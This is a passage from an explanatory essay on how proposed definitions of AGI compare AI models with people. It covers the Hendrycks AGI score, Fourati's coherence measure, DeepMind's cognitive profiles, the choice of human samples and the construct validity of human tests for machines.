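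For each task, the scheme compares a machine only with adults who have the relevant skill. For example, it compares a machine's written English with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. To reach the second level, Competent AGI, a machine would therefore have to match the median Finnish speaker at Finnish, the median chess player at chess and the median accountant at accountancy, and do the same for most other cognitive skills. No person could meet this standard, which is closer to a description of a whole population than of one of its members. Yet Morris and colleagues say that individual people are generally intelligent despite their uneven performance.

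Morris and colleagues did not say which tasks a general system must do, or how many. They expected the required share to be very high but below 100 per cent, and wanted testers to keep adding tasks. A tester could refute a claim of AGI by finding tasks that people can typically do but the system cannot. This is a sensible way to look for weaknesses, but a system could also pass because testers had not looked hard enough.

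### The AGI score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that has at least the range of mental abilities of a well-educated adult, and at least as much skill at each. Its list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by studying which mental tests the same people tend to do well on. The theory puts the *g* factor at the top, a set of broad abilities below it, and dozens of narrow abilities below those.

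The AGI score gives ten abilities 10 points each, so a machine needs 100 points, or 100 per cent, to count as AGI:

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a problem in geometry | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip around fixed dates and flights | 0 | 7 |
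| Working memory | Put a short list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address mentioned earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the way to the centre of a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Decide whether two rhythms are the same | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy as much of a passage as possible in a minute | 3 | 3 |
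| Total | | 27 | 57 |

Hendrycks and colleagues call this kind of profile "jagged" because a model can excel at some abilities and almost entirely lack others. GPT-5, for example, got full marks for mathematics but could not store new information from one conversation to the next. Hendrycks and colleagues also warn that developers can hide such gaps, such as by putting a long record of earlier work into each request so that the model seems to remember it. They call this a "capability contortion" and expect it to fail on tasks that require weeks of accumulated experience.

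The score is a share of the available marks, not a percentile. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, 100 per cent represents a highly proficient person who has mastered everything tested, which is more than a university degree requires. Burnell and colleagues object that existing measures of this kind lack robust comparisons with real people. Hendrycks and colleagues also describe the tasks without fixing the questions. Graders choose the best tests available, so two graders could give the same model different scores.

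The published scores are badly out of date. In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and in November *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) still relied on the 2025 figures. Newer models would probably score higher on several abilities. For example, GPT-5 scored zero for working out unstated rules from feedback, but GPT-6 Astra did this very well in the ARC-AGI-3 games.

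More recent evidence suggests that jagged profiles persist. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The top five models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single attempt. When they had to succeed four times out of four within a group of related questions, their average fell to 85.8 per cent. Mistakes in visual perception made up 73 per cent of all wrong answers.

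Much of the fall from one attempt to four is what we would expect from occasional mistakes. Someone who is right 97 per cent of the time, and whose mistakes are independent, will get four questions in a row right only 89 per cent of the time (0.97⁴). People make slips too, so the drop alone doesn't show that models are less reliable than people. The concentration of errors in vision is better evidence of uneven abilities.

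### DeepMind's cognitive profiles

Burnell and colleagues propose a scheme that relies more directly on human data. They divide cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones.

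A machine would first take a wide range of private tests, so that its developers could not train it on the questions. Researchers would then compare it with the human sample on each of the ten faculties separately, without adding up the results. Burnell and colleagues illustrate the method with three imaginary systems and do not score any real ones.

One reason is that many of the necessary tests did not exist. When Burnell and colleagues announced the scheme in March 2026, they also launched a competition with $200,000 in prizes for new tests of five of the ten faculties, which still needed much better ones. The five were learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition.

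### Combining uneven abilities

A total score lets strength in one ability make up for weakness in another. A machine with nine perfect scores and no long-term memory storage would get 90 per cent on the AGI score. Hendrycks and colleagues admit that such a machine would be severely limited by a kind of amnesia. They compare intelligence to an engine held back by its weakest part, although in a total, a severe weakness in one ability can count no more than slight weaknesses in several. They therefore recommend reporting the score for each ability along with the total.

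Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a stricter way to combine the scores, using the generalised mean:

generalised mean = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p)

- s₁ to s₁₀ are the scores for the ten abilities, each out of 100.
- p controls how far a high score can compensate for a low one.

When p is 1, this is the ordinary average. As p approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, the tenth root of the product of the ten scores. Lower values of p give still more weight to the weakest scores. For a machine with only two abilities, scored at 100 and 25, the result is 62.5 when p is 1, 50 when p is 0 and 40 when p is −1.

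GPT-5's geometric mean is zero because its score for memory storage is zero, and it would still be zero if the other nine scores were perfect. Fourati considers the ordinary average too generous and the results for negative values of p, such as −0.5 and −1, too harsh, and therefore proposes averaging the results for all values of p from −1 to 1. On this measure, GPT-4 scores 7 per cent and GPT-5 scores 24 per cent.

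The calculation replaces zeros with a tiny positive number to avoid some difficulties. This is why Fourati's table gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16 per cent rather than zero. Replacing the zero with a thousandth of full marks instead of a millionth would give 31 per cent. The final score is less sensitive to this choice, since leaving the zero in place would lower it only from 24 to about 22 per cent. But it depends heavily on the range of p, and averaging from 0 to 1 would raise it to about 44 per cent.

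Strict measures also depend on how finely researchers divide the abilities. If Hendrycks and colleagues had counted memory storage and retrieval as one ability, GPT-5 would have scored 20 per cent on it. The geometric mean of its nine abilities would then have been about 54 per cent instead of zero, even though the model's memory would have been no better. Fourati also applied the geometric mean to the narrower skills within each ability, and GPT-5's score for auditory processing fell from 60 per cent to almost nothing because it failed at rhythm, music and distinguishing the sounds within words.

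Fourati supports the new measure by pointing out that GPT-5's 24 per cent is close to the 18 per cent that GPT-5 Pro scored on ARC-AGI-2. This is weak support, because GPT-6.2 Astra's later near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-2 does not show that it had nearly all the abilities on Hendrycks and colleagues' list.

*The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) suggests setting a separate threshold for each family of abilities. A system's score for each family is its worst result on any of the relevant sets of tests, and it reaches a level only if it passes every threshold. Strong results therefore can't make up for weak ones, but someone has to choose the thresholds, and a system that misses one by a single mark does not reach the level.

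The best method depends on the purpose. A translator's assistant can be very useful without remembering yesterday's conversation, but one that runs a six-month building project can't. A single formula for general intelligence has to penalize the lack of memory equally in both jobs.

### Choosing the people

A percentile means little until researchers say who is in the sample. Suppose 100 adults take a music-reading test, but only 30 of them can read music. A machine that outperforms 15 of those 30 and all of the other 70 is at the 85th percentile of the whole sample. Among the 30 who can read music, the group Morris and colleagues would use, it is only at the 50th.

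*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) argues that phrases such as "better than the average human" leave at least three choices unstated: which people, which tasks, and under what conditions. The paper considers the claim that AI systems were already AGI because they outperformed a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. It finds that evidence from 2024 and 2025 supported the claim under a definition that counted only performance, but not under definitions based on capability levels, mental tests or speed of learning.

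Majumdar rejects "human-level" as a definition of AGI, partly because people differ so much in culture, education and access to tools. This variation is a good reason to specify which people a machine is compared with, but the comparison can still be informative. An examiner, for example, can rank a candidate against last year's entrants without claiming that those entrants represent humanity.

A system that scores above the human median on each of ten faculties may still match fewer than half of the people sampled on all ten, because a different half of the sample may fall below the median on each faculty. Burnell and colleagues say such a system can match "the cognitive capabilities of at least 50% of the human sample", which is true of each faculty taken separately but not necessarily of all ten together.

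A made-up population illustrates the difference. Suppose a person's score on each of ten abilities is the sum of a part common to all ten and a part specific to that ability. The eleven parts are independent and follow the same normal distribution with mean zero. Scores on any two abilities then correlate at 0.5, roughly the average correlation between human mental tests. A person is above the median on all ten only if the common part, with its sign reversed, is lower than every specific part. Each of these eleven quantities is equally likely to be the lowest, so the probability of being above the median on all ten is 1/11.

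In this population, only one person in eleven is above the median on all ten abilities. A machine above every median would have a more even profile than most people. But a machine exactly at every median would outperform only one person in eleven on all ten abilities. Another one in eleven would outperform it on all ten, and the other nine would be better at some abilities and worse at others. Passing the median on all ten is therefore a demanding test for a person, but a machine that passes it could not necessarily replace half the population.

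The 99th percentile is easier to interpret. If only 1 per cent of people outscore a machine on each of ten faculties, those groups together make up at most 10 per cent of people, so at least 90 per cent do not outscore the machine on any faculty tested.

### People who would fall short of 100 per cent

Some well-educated, successful people would have an AGI score well below 100 per cent. A profoundly deaf adult could lose all 10 points for auditory processing and another 2 for auditory working memory. Nobody would conclude from the resulting maximum of 88 that deaf people lack general intelligence.

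Hendrycks and colleagues leave out touch and movement because they want to measure the mind rather than "the quality of its actuators or sensors". Ears are sensors too, so the same reasoning would count against including much of auditory processing. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* takes its list of broad human abilities from the psychologist Kevin McGrew, and that list also includes smell, touch and awareness of the body's movements. Including hearing but not these other senses is reasonable for software that talks to people, but it reflects what developers want from a machine more than a theory of intelligence.

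A person with severe amnesia could lose up to 10 points out of 100 for long-term memory storage. Henry Molaison, an American, could hardly form any lasting memories of new events after brain surgery in 1953. He could still hold a conversation, and in 1955 he scored 112 on an intelligence test, which is above average, but he needed care for the rest of his life. A total score of 90 per cent would make his condition seem minor, while a geometric mean of zero would imply that he had no general intelligence.

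These cases do not refute a definition that applies only to machines. Someone could define AGI as matching a well-educated adult who has no hearing loss or amnesia, and test machines against that standard. A score of 100 per cent would then be good evidence that a machine had general intelligence, but a lower score would not show that the machine lacked it.

### The quality of human baselines

Even a well-chosen group gives misleading results if researchers test it badly. In 2025 Kevin Wei and colleagues reviewed 115 human baselines used to evaluate AI models, found methodological shortcomings, and published a checklist for designing and reporting better baselines.

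*HumanVQA* (2026) examined the reports of 101 benchmarks that test whether models can understand pictures. Only 49 reported a human baseline. Of these, one stated how much time people had to answer, and one gave the resolution of their screens. Such details can determine whether a model beats the people it is compared with. A person who sees a crowded photograph for two seconds may have to guess how many people are in it, while someone with a minute and a large screen can count them.

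Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, developers who compare a model with people should state how many people took part, their qualifications, how the researchers recruited them, what resources they could use and how their test differed from the model's. If there is no human baseline, developers should explain why one would be inappropriate or impractical.

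Differences in effort also complicate the comparison. A model attempts every question, whereas a bored or badly paid participant may click through a long test at random. Researchers can offer bonuses for correct answers, as Epoch AI did for its board game, but the baseline then measures how motivated people perform. This may be the right comparison for an employer, whose staff are also paid for their effort.

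### Whether a test measures the same thing in a machine

Psychologists use tests to measure constructs. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *AI Model Evaluation* defines a cognitive construct as an abstract ability or form of knowledge that a researcher wants to measure, such as the ability to do mathematics. A test has construct validity if it measures the intended construct in the group taking it. A test that is valid for people can be invalid for machines, because the two may succeed or fail for different reasons.

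In a digit-span test, an examiner reads out a list of digits and the person repeats it. Most adults can repeat about seven. The test is useful because people have to hold the digits in a limited working memory, which they also need for mental arithmetic and for following complicated instructions. A language model receives the digits as part of its input and can look back at them while it answers. It may repeat hundreds correctly and still lose track of a changing situation. Hendrycks and colleagues say that GPT-5 was better than GPT-4 at managing long texts, but both models got full marks for textual working memory because the tasks were too easy to show the difference.

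Reaction time has the opposite problem, since it can change when a machine's abilities don't. In people, it partly reflects how efficiently the nervous system works. A model's response time also depends on its chips, the internet connection and how many other customers are using it, so faster chips alone could raise its score. Hendrycks and colleagues make speed a tenth of the total score, whereas Burnell and colleagues would measure it separately because it depends so much on hardware.

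Tools raise a related difficulty. Burnell and colleagues note that if a model can search the internet during a test of historical knowledge, the test measures its ability to search and not its memory. They would still evaluate a system with its built-in tools and give people the same ones. Hendrycks and colleagues are more inclined to see such tools as hiding a weakness. The source of an answer hardly matters to someone who only wants to know the date of a battle, but it matters a great deal to someone who wants to predict how the system will do without a connection.

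*When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) describes evidence that human tests can rank models wrongly. Researchers compared models' scores on human psychological questionnaires with their behaviour on matching practical tasks. The two rankings disagreed, and for sexism and racism they ran in opposite directions. These questionnaires measure attitudes, so the result does not carry over directly to tests of memory or reasoning, but it does show that a test that works for people is not necessarily valid for machines. The paper also notes that a test can produce consistent scores while measuring the wrong thing.

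The list of abilities may itself be a poor fit for machines. Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory is based on differences between people, so, like the *g* factor, it can leave out an ability that everyone shares and a machine lacks. Machines might also differ from one another in other ways than people do, so two abilities that usually go together in people may not go together in models.

Researchers can check a test's validity by seeing whether its scores predict performance outside the test. If a memory test is valid for machines, models that do well on it should be better at remembering a customer's instructions a week later. Burnell and colleagues accept that researchers still have to demonstrate such links for their ten faculties.

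### Abilities outside the human range

A human profile leaves out abilities that people lack. Bats and dolphins navigate by echolocation, but they would get no credit for it on the AGI score. Some machines can measure distances with laser pulses (LiDAR) or generate a detailed image directly. Burnell and colleagues mention both abilities and expect later versions of their scheme to include such abilities. They already make a partial exception for understanding text, which language models receive directly as data but people have to see, hear or feel. They suggest that an AGI should understand a text at least as well as a person who reads it.

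Percentiles can't measure abilities that no person has, because any machine with such an ability outperforms the whole human sample. Morris and colleagues' Superhuman level allows for these abilities, such as communicating with animals. But a laser rangefinder also does something no person can. Outperforming everyone isn't enough to make an ability important, so someone still has to decide which of these abilities count as intelligence.

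Hernández-Orallo, who devised the C-Test, has proposed a more radical solution called universal psychometrics. He and his colleagues want tests for any system that acts and receives feedback, including people, other animals, machines and groups. The examiner would adapt the presentation and rewards to each kind of participant, for example by rewarding an ape with fruit and a program with points. They would measure a task's difficulty by its computational properties, such as the complexity of its simplest solution, instead of by how many people fail it.

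In an early trial in 2011, Javier Insa-Cabrera and colleagues gave people and a simple learning program the same abstract exercises, in which they moved between cells and received rewards. The program did about as well as the people. The researchers reasonably suspected that the test had missed much of what makes people intelligent. The scores alone could also have meant that people are less intelligent than they think, so the researchers were relying on what they already knew about the abilities of people and simple programs. Even a test designed without reference to people may therefore need to be checked against what is known about human abilities.

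### The defence of the human standard

Hendrycks and colleagues justify their choice by calling people "the only existing example of general intelligence". LeCun would reject the example, and others would add crows or apes, but few researchers who accept that general intelligence exists would leave people out. Human psychology also has a century of tests and data, while no comparable research exists on minds in general. Human psychology is therefore a reasonable place to start looking for abilities that might matter for solving many kinds of problem.

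The defence supports this starting point better than it supports the details of any score. One example can't show which of its features are essential and which are accidents of history. People have a memory for events and a sense of rhythm, but the human case alone doesn't show that a general intelligence needs either. It also doesn't explain why each of ten abilities should be worth exactly 10 points. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that other weights could be reasonable, and Burnell and colleagues say that some human faculties may be irrelevant to machines.
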